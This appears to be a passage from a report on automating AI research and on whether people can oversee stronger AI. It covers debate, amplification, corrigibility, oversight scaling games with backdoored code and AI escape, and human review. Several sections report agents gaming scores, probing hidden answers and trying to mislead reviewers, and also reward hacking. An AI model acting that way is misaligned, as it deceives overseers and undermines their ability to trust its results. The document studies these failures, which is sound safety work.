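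1. Find a moment where the researcher took a detour, meaning a direction that led the session astray before it got back on track. Anthropic found 129.
2. Show a model only the work from before the detour.
3. Ask the model what it would do next.
4. Have a separate Claude, which can see how the session turned out, decide whether the model or the researcher suggested the better step.

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026.

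Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had gone wrong, which favors the models, so the 51% figure doesn't show that they have caught up with people. Anthropic acknowledges this and uses the researcher's choice as a fixed baseline for comparing models over time.

It also ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

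Together the two results give a rough estimate of how often a model would win overall, assuming that every decision is either a detour or a strong move, that the samples are typical, and that the 20% applies to Mythos Preview. If a fraction *p* of a researcher's decisions are detours, the model wins 0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) of the time. If one decision in five is a detour, the model wins 29% of the time. It would win half the time only if about 68% of the researcher's decisions were detours. Good researchers presumably take fewer detours than that, so people probably still had the better judgement overall in these sessions.

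Another difficulty is that the judge has a record of where the researcher's choice led but has to estimate where the model's suggestion would have led. When the researcher took a detour, the judge is comparing an idea that failed with one that was never tried, which probably inflates the 64%. When the researcher's move was strong, the record shows that it worked, which probably lowers the 20%. Anthropic ran the second test to check for bias in the judge, and it showed that a Claude judge won't automatically side with a Claude model. It can't show what would have happened if somebody had followed the model's advice.

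The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone, since both models were tested on the same moments. It suggests that a model can already be a useful second opinion. A researcher who always followed the model's advice would give up many good decisions to avoid the bad ones, and she can't tell in advance which of her decisions are detours. But she could ask the model before committing to something expensive and reconsider if it disagrees.

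### Agents alone with a research question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on whole research projects, which are harder than making a suggestion. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, were given the central questions of two unpublished papers, so they couldn't look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, additional computing credits and web access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

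The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers. One scored 2 out of 6 overall and the other 1. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like those the authors had taken. The main problem was that they then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, found no effect, and presented the failure as a discovery.

The agents also failed to act on criticism. They had AI reviewers assess their drafts, and in dozens of rounds the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The reviews identified many of the faults the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats when they should have redesigned the study. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They finished with more than half of the model budget unspent, and their papers broke the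 conference's formatting rules.

The test covered only two papers, so it is closer to a pair of case studies than a measurement. The authors who graded the submissions knew that an AI had written them, and may have favoured their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures probably weren't specific to one model. Stronger models have appeared since. Still, this is a harder test than the blind review that one of The AI Scientist's papers passed, because these graders had spent months on the exact question. It also resembles how a laboratory would delegate research, with a person handing over a question and deciding whether the answer is useful.

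### An agent that rewrites its own code

Agents do much better when they can measure their success with a number. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI that improves a research agent by rewriting it. The system has two nested loops.

In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a score to improve. It tries one edit after another until a fixed budget runs out, then submits its best solution. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the research agent's own code and the grades of earlier versions, and proposes a rewrite. The rewritten agent attempts the same tasks, and the system keeps it only if it earns a higher grade than every earlier version.

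The grade is an average over *T* tasks:

*g*(*a*) = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ) / *T*

Here *a* is the version of the agent, and each *r* is the score of its submitted solution on one task, with *r*ₜ the score on the last task. These scores are computed on private data that the agent never sees. While it works it sees only a separate public score, so it can't raise its grade by fitting its solution to the private data. Every version has the same budget, so no version can get a better grade through a larger budget.

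AIDE² changes only the *harness*, the code around a language model that controls what the agent tries next, what it remembers and how it checks its work. The underlying language models stayed the same. People also fixed the tasks, the budgets, the private data and the rule for deciding which rewrites to keep. Chen and colleagues' term for this is bounded self-refinement, since the system could not change its own evaluator.

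Over eight days without human help, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final version also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks not used in the selection, including one on weather forecasting, which the original tasks did not cover. On a separate set of tasks, the rate of *reward hacking* (raising a score without doing the intended job) fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent.

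The gap between eight days and two years overstates the system's advantage, because the system started from a stripped-down version of an agent that people had designed, which already contained many of their ideas. Two further complete runs kept only two and four rewrites.

The main run was also recursive only in a limited sense, because the agent that proposed the rewrites was always the one Weco's engineers had built. Each improved agent became the code that the next round edited, but it didn't do the editing. Good's intelligence explosion requires the better machine to be a better *builder* of machines. When Srikanth and colleagues had one of the improved agents propose the rewrites, it found further improvements. But the results were too noisy for them to tell whether it did this better than the engineers' agent, and more runs were too expensive.

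### Who does each step now

Companies don't publish a full account of who makes which decision, but people and AI now divide the six steps of AI development from the beginning of this report roughly as follows.

| Step | Who mostly does it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a goal | People | OpenAI says that people set its research priorities |
| Propose a change | People and AI | Models sometimes suggest better next steps than researchers, and agents can generate plausible research directions |
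| Run the experiment | AI, with people stepping in | Claude writes most of Anthropic's merged code; over half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed intervention |
| Evaluate the result | Automatic tests where a score exists, people where it doesn't | AIDE² selected its own rewrites by score; Kirgis and colleagues' agents misjudged what their results were worth |
| Approve the change | People, with AI reviewers | At Anthropic, engineers review code and an automated Claude reviewer also checks proposed changes |
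| Train the next model | People decide, AI helps with the work | OpenAI says that people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system |

People and AI divide the work within individual steps as well as between them. At the evaluation step, for instance, an agent may run every test and draw every graph, while a person decides whether to believe the result. McCandlish summarizes METR's findings as showing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

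### Will people go on choosing the problems?

Many researchers expect the first row of the table to change last, or never. Anthropic describes choosing which problems matter as a human advantage "for now". OpenAI reports that high-level planning remains a minimal fraction of what its agents write, but it would be a small fraction even if agents did all the planning, because plans are short. "Drop the memory project and work on data quality" is one sentence, and the code that follows may run to thousands of lines.

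The experiments don't settle the matter either, because in nearly all of them people supplied the problem. Anthropic's researchers chose what to investigate before any model suggested a next step. Kirgis and colleagues supplied finished research questions, and Weco chose AIDE²'s tasks. When Li and colleagues let an agent choose its own subject for a benchmark, the benchmark was far too easy, but that was a single run. So there is good evidence that people choose the problems today, but very little about how well AI would choose them.

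People will probably keep the role of choosing research programmes for a while, partly because feedback on those choices is slow. A model can learn from a million coding attempts because a test marks each one within seconds. It may take a year to learn whether a research programme was worth starting, and a company starts only a small number of them. Nobody learns how the rejected programmes would have gone.

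Anthropic gives two reasons to doubt that this will last. The first is that research taste may be one more ability that models lack for a time and then acquire, as they did with explaining why a joke is funny. The second is that most progress in AI is incremental. Developers make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it. In this kind of work, the next problem to solve is often obvious, as when a training run crashes, so choosing it doesn't require exceptional taste.

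By March 2028, OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. This target shows that at least one leading company doesn't assume in its plans that people must choose the research problems, though it isn't evidence that OpenAI will succeed. AI will probably take over smaller choices first, such as which experiment to run next. People may go on deciding the purpose of the research for much longer, because that depends on what they want as well as on research skill.

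People could also keep choosing projects in name while models make more and more of the choice. Anthropic says that working with its models has produced far more ideas than it has the capacity to pursue. A research director with 200 proposals and time to read ten might ask a model to rank them, then read the top ten and pick one. She would have chosen the project, but the model would have rejected 190 proposals she never saw. She could partly check its ranking by reading a few randomly selected rejects each month to see whether she would have rejected them too.

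## Can people supervise a system that knows more than they do?

A research director who reads a few of the proposals a model rejected learns something only if she can tell a good proposal from a bad one. Training has the same limit. Developers reward a model for output that people judge to be good, so where people can't tell good output from bad, the model learns to produce whatever looks good to them.

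*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by who or what can evaluate the results. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can judge how well a car drives. But nobody can reliably judge a design for a city's transport system just by looking at it. People could build the system and wait several years to see how well it works, but a model would learn very slowly from such delayed feedback. Developers therefore tend to use a stand-in that is easier to measure, such as how satisfied users say they are. A model trained hard on reported satisfaction may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

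*Scalable oversight* means methods that let people supervise systems more capable than they are, usually with help from AI. Each method is designed to get a lot of supervision from a small amount of human judgement.

### From labels to principles

For years, people helped train AI systems by labelling examples. They marked a photograph "cat", or read two answers from a chatbot and picked the better one. A second model learned to predict those choices and then rewarded the chatbot in their place, but people still had to make thousands of separate judgements.

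*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, replaced many of those judgements with a short list of principles written by people, which might include an instruction to prefer the less harmful answer. The model answers a provocative request, criticises its answer against one of the principles and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and these choices supply the reward for further training. In the original work, the principles replaced only human judgements about harm, and people still labelled answers for helpfulness.

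One written principle can now decide a huge number of cases, which saves labour and lets outsiders read the rules. But if the model misreads the principle, it repeats the error in every case. A principle is also only as useful as the judgement of the model applying it. "Prefer the sounder safety argument" achieves little if the model can't tell which argument is sounder, and a person who can't tell either has no way to find out that the model is failing.

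### A person and many copies

Christiano and his co-authors proposed *iterated amplification* for questions that are too big for one person. Suppose an engineer must decide whether a 40,000-line rewrite of some training code is safe to approve. The method works like this:

1. The engineer breaks the question into smaller ones. Which files changed? Does any change touch the correctness checks? Does the new code treat rare inputs differently?
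2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions.
3. The engineer combines their answers into a verdict on the whole rewrite.
4. Developers train a new model to give, by itself, the answer that the engineer and the copies gave together.
5. The engineer takes on harder questions with copies of the new model, and the cycle repeats.

At first the model is untrained and the engineer does all the work. Later she mostly coordinates. The way she splits questions and combines the replies implicitly sets the standard for a good answer, so nobody writes one down. To save her time, the developers also train another model to predict her decisions and use it in her place for most of the training.

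Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five puzzles, such as finding the shortest route between two points in a network. A model trained this way learned almost as quickly as one trained directly on correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But the puzzles had known solutions, and a hand-written program took the person's place. The experiment shows that the training process can work, but it didn't test whether people can break real research questions into pieces.

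The safety argument for amplification has the form of a mathematical induction. Call the first model X₀ and the model after *n* rounds Xₙ. Call a model "trustworthy" if it tries to do what its overseer wants. The argument needs three premises:

- **Base case:** X₀ is trustworthy.
- **Amplification:** if Xₙ is trustworthy, then the team made up of the person and copies of Xₙ is trustworthy too.
- **Imitation:** if that team is trustworthy, then so is Xₙ₊₁, the model trained to imitate it.

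If all three hold, every later model is trustworthy, however capable it becomes. The team must also be more capable than a single copy, or the rounds achieve nothing. The base case is easiest to defend because people can examine a weak model without help.

Amplification can fail even when every copy is honest. One copy may report that the new code skips a slow calculation, and another that a later step depends on that calculation. Unless the engineer puts the two reports together, she will approve broken code. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, a study of teams of AI agents that Anthropic summarises, provides some evidence for the claim in its title. Amplification puts a person in charge of the team, which may help, but the developers can't assume that a team will be aligned because its members are.

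Imitation can fail if the new model matches the team on the training questions but behaves differently elsewhere. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of amplification in which the person and copies of the model also inspect the model whenever it changes. This gives people a chance to catch a bad imitation early, although the copies may share the model's blind spots.

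### Would a correctable system build correctable successors?

An induction that allows no errors would fail in practice, because no training process copies anything perfectly. Christiano argues that some errors shrink. His 2017 essay *Corrigibility* uses that word for a broad willingness to be corrected. A corrigible system helps people find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control.

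An AI assistant might wrongly believe that its user prefers short reports to thorough ones. If its goal is to produce short reports, it will build a successor with the same goal, and the mistake will persist. If its goal is to do what the user wants, it has a reason to build a successor that understands her better, because it can tell she would want that even though it is wrong about the reports. Christiano concludes that developers only need to get a system's values close enough to right that it helps them with the rest. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small stumble leads back to the path, rather than along a balance beam.

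Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, doubts both this claim and the induction it supports. He worries that a system may seem correctable while it is weak, then behave in extreme, unforeseen ways once it is intelligent enough to reconsider whether to accept correction. He would therefore rely on corrigibility only if people could write it down simply enough to check. Christiano expects corrigibility to be part of how the system reasons, rather than a rule it might examine and reject. He also argues that a system needs little insight to predict that people dislike being deceived, and that more capable systems should predict this better. But he concedes that a learned habit of accepting correction could break down in unfamiliar situations, and he calls his argument "not at all formal".

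Yudkowsky objects to amplification by imagining a vast bureaucracy of decent people who each work for one day, know a little algebra and pass notes to one another. By following the notes, they might carry out advanced mathematics that none of them understands. Their decency would then have no effect on the result, because nobody could tell whether the mathematics served a good or bad purpose. Christiano replies that bad goals come from particular kinds of optimisation, and he hopes to combine the workers in ways that avoid those kinds. He agrees that the problem returns if the workers end up running a powerful search that they don't understand. The two mainly disagree about whether people can split difficult thinking into parts that somebody understands, and Christiano suggests settling that by experiment.

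Yudkowsky also doubts the imitation step. He argues that a system able to copy a person perfectly would be so capable that it would already be dangerous to build, while an imperfect copy may have faults that its examiners can't see. For example, a program might solve every Rubik's Cube it is given while secretly sending out radio signals, which no test of cube-solving would reveal. Christiano accepts that imitation will be imperfect. He wants a more capable overseer to look inside the new model, which he considers a hard problem in its own right.

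The claim about correctable successors is plausible for a system that is already correctable. It gives developers more room for error, but they still have to make the first system correctable. The claim also assumes that somebody can supply the corrections. The user who got unwanted short reports will soon complain, but an engineer who can't see what is wrong with a safety test won't know to correct it, and even a perfectly obedient system will carry the mistake forward.

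### Letting two models argue

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having one model look for faults in another's answer. A person asks a question, and two copies of a model defend opposing answers. They take turns making short statements, in which they can reply to each other, and the person then picks a winner. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser, so each copy gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

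In the earlier example of the 40,000-line rewrite, one debater claims the code is safe, and the other answers that line 3,112 skips the calculation for a rare kind of input. The engineer can read that line and see who is right without understanding the whole program, even if finding the line took superhuman skill. If false claims usually depend on some false step like this, refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one, and honesty becomes the winning strategy.

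Irving and his co-authors support this with a result from complexity theory, the mathematics of how hard problems are. A board game might last 20 moves, ten for each side, with ten options at every move. Proving that White can force a win requires giving White's answer to every possible series of Black moves. That makes ten billion (10¹⁰) lines of play, too many for any judge to read. But if one debater plays White and the other plays Black, the judge watches a single game of 20 moves. If both play perfectly, the result shows whether White can force a win.

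A judge with limited time who reads a single argument can settle problems in NP, the class whose solutions come with short proofs. The same judge watching an ideal debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most experts believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, that the judge never misreads the final position, and that the question comes down to something the judge can check. Real debaters may miss the flaw in a long argument, or may need more time to explain it than the judge will give them. They might also cooperate to fool the judge. Many questions about safety can't be settled by checking a single line. For example, two experts can read the same experiment on a model's honesty and disagree about how much it proves.

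Early experiments were encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. But these judges were at a disadvantage only because they hadn't read the story, which a quotation can fix, and a judge who can't understand the material even after reading all of it is in a worse position.

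### What happens as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes with the gap in ability between the supervisor and the system it supervises. They had AI models play four games in which one model tried to defeat oversight and another, usually weaker, tried to maintain it. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games for every one lost. They then estimated how often a supervisor would succeed against a system 400 points above it in general ability.

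| Game | What the supervisor must do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the hidden killer in a group before it eliminates too many players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious code hidden in a program that passes its tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a story told by a third model | 9.4% |

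The supervisor's 51.7% success rate in debate is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing, though it is far higher than the rates in the other games. In every game, the supervisor's chances fall further as the gap widens.

The detailed results are more encouraging than the totals. In the main debate test, more capable judges performed better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for forms of oversight like this, in which extra ability helps the supervisor more than the system being supervised. This is good advice for AI supervisors, but human judges aren't upgraded every few months, so they benefit only if AI assistance improves their judgement.

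The percentages themselves deserve little weight. The researchers told the models to behave badly in simplified games, and people could often have spotted the hidden code easily. The researchers also didn't run whole chains of supervision, so they had to extrapolate from lines fitted to these results.

Their mathematics is more useful, because it shows what happens to an induction whose steps sometimes fail. If a supervisor has skill *G* at a game and its opponent has skill *H*, both in Elo points, the supervisor wins with probability

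*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Developers facing a 400-point gap can try to cross it in one step, or they can have a weak model supervise a slightly stronger one, which supervises the next, and so on. Each smaller step is safer, but every step has to succeed. The table applies the formula to two invented cases. In one, supervision is so much easier than escape that the supervisor would have a 400-point advantage against an equally capable opponent. In the other, it has no such advantage. Both cases assume that the steps are independent and that skill at the game rises in line with general ability.

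| Number of steps | Gap at each step | Chance that all steps succeed, with the advantage | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 points | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 200 points | 58% | 6% |
| 4 | 100 points | 52% | 2% |
| 10 | 40 points | 31% | 0.03% |

With the advantage, one intermediate supervisor helps, but a long chain of them is worse than none. Without it, every added step makes failure more likely. Christiano hopes developers can keep each gap small, but small gaps are therefore not enough. Each step also has to be very reliable, or people have to be able to notice and repair a failure before the next step begins.

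### Models that research supervision

AI might find better supervision methods if people need them. A common test problem for such methods is *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a weak model stands in for human supervisors. Researchers train a stronger model on the weak model's labels, which are often wrong. They hope the stronger model will draw on its earlier training rather than reproduce the errors in the labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With training adjusted to favour its own confident answers, GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, and far better than the model that supplied the labels.

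The standard score is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is how well the student does when it trains on correct answers. With a teacher score of 60%, a student score of 75% and a ceiling of 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how nine Anthropic agents reached 97% on this score in April 2026, against 23% for two human researchers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, looked for ways to train a small model to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The two researchers, who also co-wrote the paper, got their score by tuning four published methods.

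The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some of the 97% may come from fitting the test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that, on new subjects, the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. Their second-best recovered 75% in mathematics and made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They tried only one idea, with a simple way of scoring, so a better attempt might succeed. Still, the agents had found methods that suited particular models and data, which the researchers could not tell from the high score alone.

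The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the student to choose it and ignore the teacher. Others worked out the hidden answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score went up. When the researchers blocked one trick, the agents found others. The researchers were able to detect and disqualify these entries because they still understood the methods. Wen and colleagues say that checking a solution took them far less time than inventing it would have.

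By August, a follow-up had moved from this stand-in problem to faults in real models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to reduce, including deception, flattery and obedience to malicious instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents proposed training methods, tried them on a small model in runs of about half an hour and shared the results. The score was a geometric mean over several tests, so a method scored zero if there was any test it didn't improve. A separate check rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

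For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly appeared in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research also proposed methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, and the researchers don't present it as fair. The people had up to eight hours to design a method and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents can make that many attempts, at about $4 an hour each, so the comparison still shows the value of cheap trial and error.

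The agents did about equally well in 30 runs that started from a person's idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction. By contrast, the April agents made much more progress when people gave each of them a different, vague starting point, because otherwise they all pursued similar ideas. The later agents were newer, began with a shared review of the literature, and received specific proposals from people. Any of these could explain the difference. Human suggestions about method may already be worth little, at least for problems with a good way to score results.

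The experiment closest to Christiano's induction had a weaker model work on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet needed only about 2,400 examples. However, it had used the same audit to guide its improvements, so the 65% is probably inflated. The early version had also already received some alignment training, and the two models were close in ability.

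### Who checks the automated researchers?

In the August study, other copies of Claude did most of the checking. One read each method's code before training and rejected any that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers. Another compared the code with a short paper in which the agent had to describe its method before seeing any results. Afterwards, a monitor searched all 1,601 attempts for cheating and found it in 39, or 2.4%. In most of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight, it had tried to mislead the reviewer. One agent planned to describe a forbidden kind of training data as a "generic pressure pattern".

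The true rate could be higher than 2.4%, since the monitor and the agents were the same model and may share blind spots. Chen, Wen and Kirchner add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The hidden test and the separate scoring system gave better protection because the agents couldn't reach them.

People had designed that protection and chosen the ten faults, the tests that defined them, the forbidden shortcuts and the abilities that a method must not damage. So they had moved from proposing solutions to deciding what counts as one, and their mistakes there affect everything the agents do afterwards. If nobody has noticed a fault, it has no test and the agents will not work on it. Some faults may show up only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each attempt slow and expensive, so the researchers worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

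*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that the most important judgements will never have a score like this. Somebody must combine all the evidence into an estimate of whether the next model is safe to use, which a developer might present as a safety case. Nobody can check that estimate by releasing the model and seeing whether it causes a disaster. People have to infer the answer from indirect tests, and their judgement on such questions may be wrong in consistent ways.

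More research doesn't necessarily help, because the papers may share a mistaken assumption. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong may be around 10%. Papers by copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions, and a reviewer who reads them one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them. Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods such as debate don't solve this, because these methods break a question into parts but lack a good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

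They also expect AI's mistakes to be harder to spot than a colleague's. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. AI will also make some mistakes that no human researcher would make and no reviewer would think to look for. For instance, an agent testing whether a model secretly plots might give the test file a name that reveals its purpose to that model. These problems can arise even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

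The argument is persuasive about the final safety judgement, but less so about the research that feeds into it. Human scientists also share assumptions and make mistakes that reviewers miss, and no experiment has yet shown whether their errors or an AI's are harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues propose hiding errors in a collection of research papers to see whether reviewers with AI assistants can find them. They also propose giving non-experts questions that only experts can judge, and measuring how much closer a method such as debate brings them to the experts' answers. Developers could run both tests now. But both require someone who knows the right answers, so neither can directly measure how well people would supervise a system that knows more than every expert.

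## Do people who check AI work catch its mistakes?

Someone who can spot a mistake may still miss it because she is bored, rushed or out of practice. Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined what happens to factory operators and pilots when computers take over most of the control. A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates everything she can. People are left with the tasks she couldn't work out how to automate, and they also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

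Taking over is difficult partly because skills fade without use. An experienced operator changes a plant's temperature in a few smooth moves, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After months of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. She also has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the plant needs more skill than normal, and she lacks a feel for its current state. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to get that feel, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

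Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happened on it. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" to monitor a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than people. Its operators have no obvious basis for choosing which decisions to reject, so they can only ask whether a decision looks acceptable.

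An engineer who used to write training code and now approves an agent's code can probably still review it well, because she spent years writing it. She is in much the same position as the former manual operators who worked in the automated plants of Bainbridge's day. Bainbridge reported a concern that those plants were relying on manual skills that later generations of operators wouldn't have.

### When mistakes are rare

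*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. Suppose a model's last two hundred code changes were all fine, and the next one contains an odd line. The engineer reviewing it notices the line, assumes it is there for a reason, and approves the change. This differs from a lapse of attention, in which she never notices the line. Both become more likely as the model improves.

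Code can become safer even as its reviewer gets much worse at catching faults. Suppose she reviews 1,000 changes a month, 5% are faulty, and she catches 80% of the faults, so ten get through. A better model then cuts the fault rate to 0.5%. Because faults are now so rare, she catches only 20% of them, but only four get through.

But she now catches one fault a month instead of forty, and the four she misses may be the subtle ones. Her employer will also find it hard to tell how well she is doing, because a month with 999 approvals and one rejection could mean that the model is excellent, that she has stopped reading, or both.

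### Does a person improve the result?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and the two did together. The researchers put the 370 comparisons from these experiments on one scale using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium.

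On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). A company that cared only about the measured result would therefore have done better to use just the stronger of the two.

The outcome depended heavily on which of them was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments shows the contrast neatly, because the AI was equally accurate in both tasks:

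| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. For example, someone who can't recognize fake reviews also can't tell whether the AI has judged a review correctly.

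Some simple arithmetic shows why this gets harder as AI improves. Let *e* be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, *c* the share of those wrong answers that a person corrects, and *f* the share of right answers that she changes to wrong ones. Her involvement changes the accuracy by

*ec* − (1 − *e*)*f*

which is positive only if *c*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. Suppose she corrects 60% of the AI's mistakes and spoils 10% of its right answers:

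| AI's accuracy alone | Accuracy with her | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81% | +11 points |
| 90% | 87% | −3 points |
| 99% | 89.7% | −9.3 points |

Her skill is the same in every row. With the most accurate AI, she would correct as many answers as she spoils only if she were 99 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one.

This argument is weaker for an engineer who can only approve a change or send it back, since her wrong rejections only waste time. If the AI is right 90% of the time, then out of every 100 changes she would stop six of the ten faulty ones but also send back nine of the 90 good ones. That might be worthwhile for code that carries over to the next model, but a nuisance for a script that somebody will run once. People therefore do more good with a veto than with the power to substitute their own answer, at least when the AI is better than they are.

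The experiments also mostly predate today's models, since they appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. About 85% of the comparisons involved choosing from a fixed set of options. In the roughly 10% that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone (*g* = 0.19), though the difference could be chance. Results varied widely between experiments. The analysis leaves out any task that the person or the AI couldn't attempt alone, and it measures performance, not whether people kept control.

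Showing people the AI's explanation, or how confident it was, made no detectable difference to how well people and AI performed together. Developers who plan to attach a written justification to each change should test whether it makes reviewers more effective.

Chess shows how a person's contribution can shrink over time. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, world champion Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs using three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a good method of working with a machine could beat a strong player with a worse method. For some years people cited such teams as proof that a person and a computer would outplay a computer alone.

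Chess programs have since become so much stronger than any grandmaster that a person who overrules one usually makes the move worse. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use programs, most top-level games now end in draws, which leaves little room for human skill to show. These tournament results can't show exactly when people stopped helping. Chess is also an unfavourable case for people because its rules define winning, whereas a person checking AI research may have to decide whether the result was worth having.

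### Learning and losing the skill

If people help mainly where they know the task well, it matters whether they can learn or keep a skill while AI does the work. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on learning with 52 programmers. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library, new to them, for running several operations at once. Half had access to a chat assistant, built on GPT-4o, that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and explaining the ideas behind the library, all of which they would need to do to check an AI's code.

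The programmers who had used AI weren't significantly faster on average, and they scored 17% lower on the quiz. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, notes that the quiz covered ideas the programmers had used only minutes before. According to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*, the gap in scores was largest in debugging, or finding out why code fails.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and identified six ways in which people used the assistant:

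| How the programmer used AI | Time taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Handed over the coding | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Relied on it more and more | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors, over and over | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then worked to understand it | 24 minutes | 86% |

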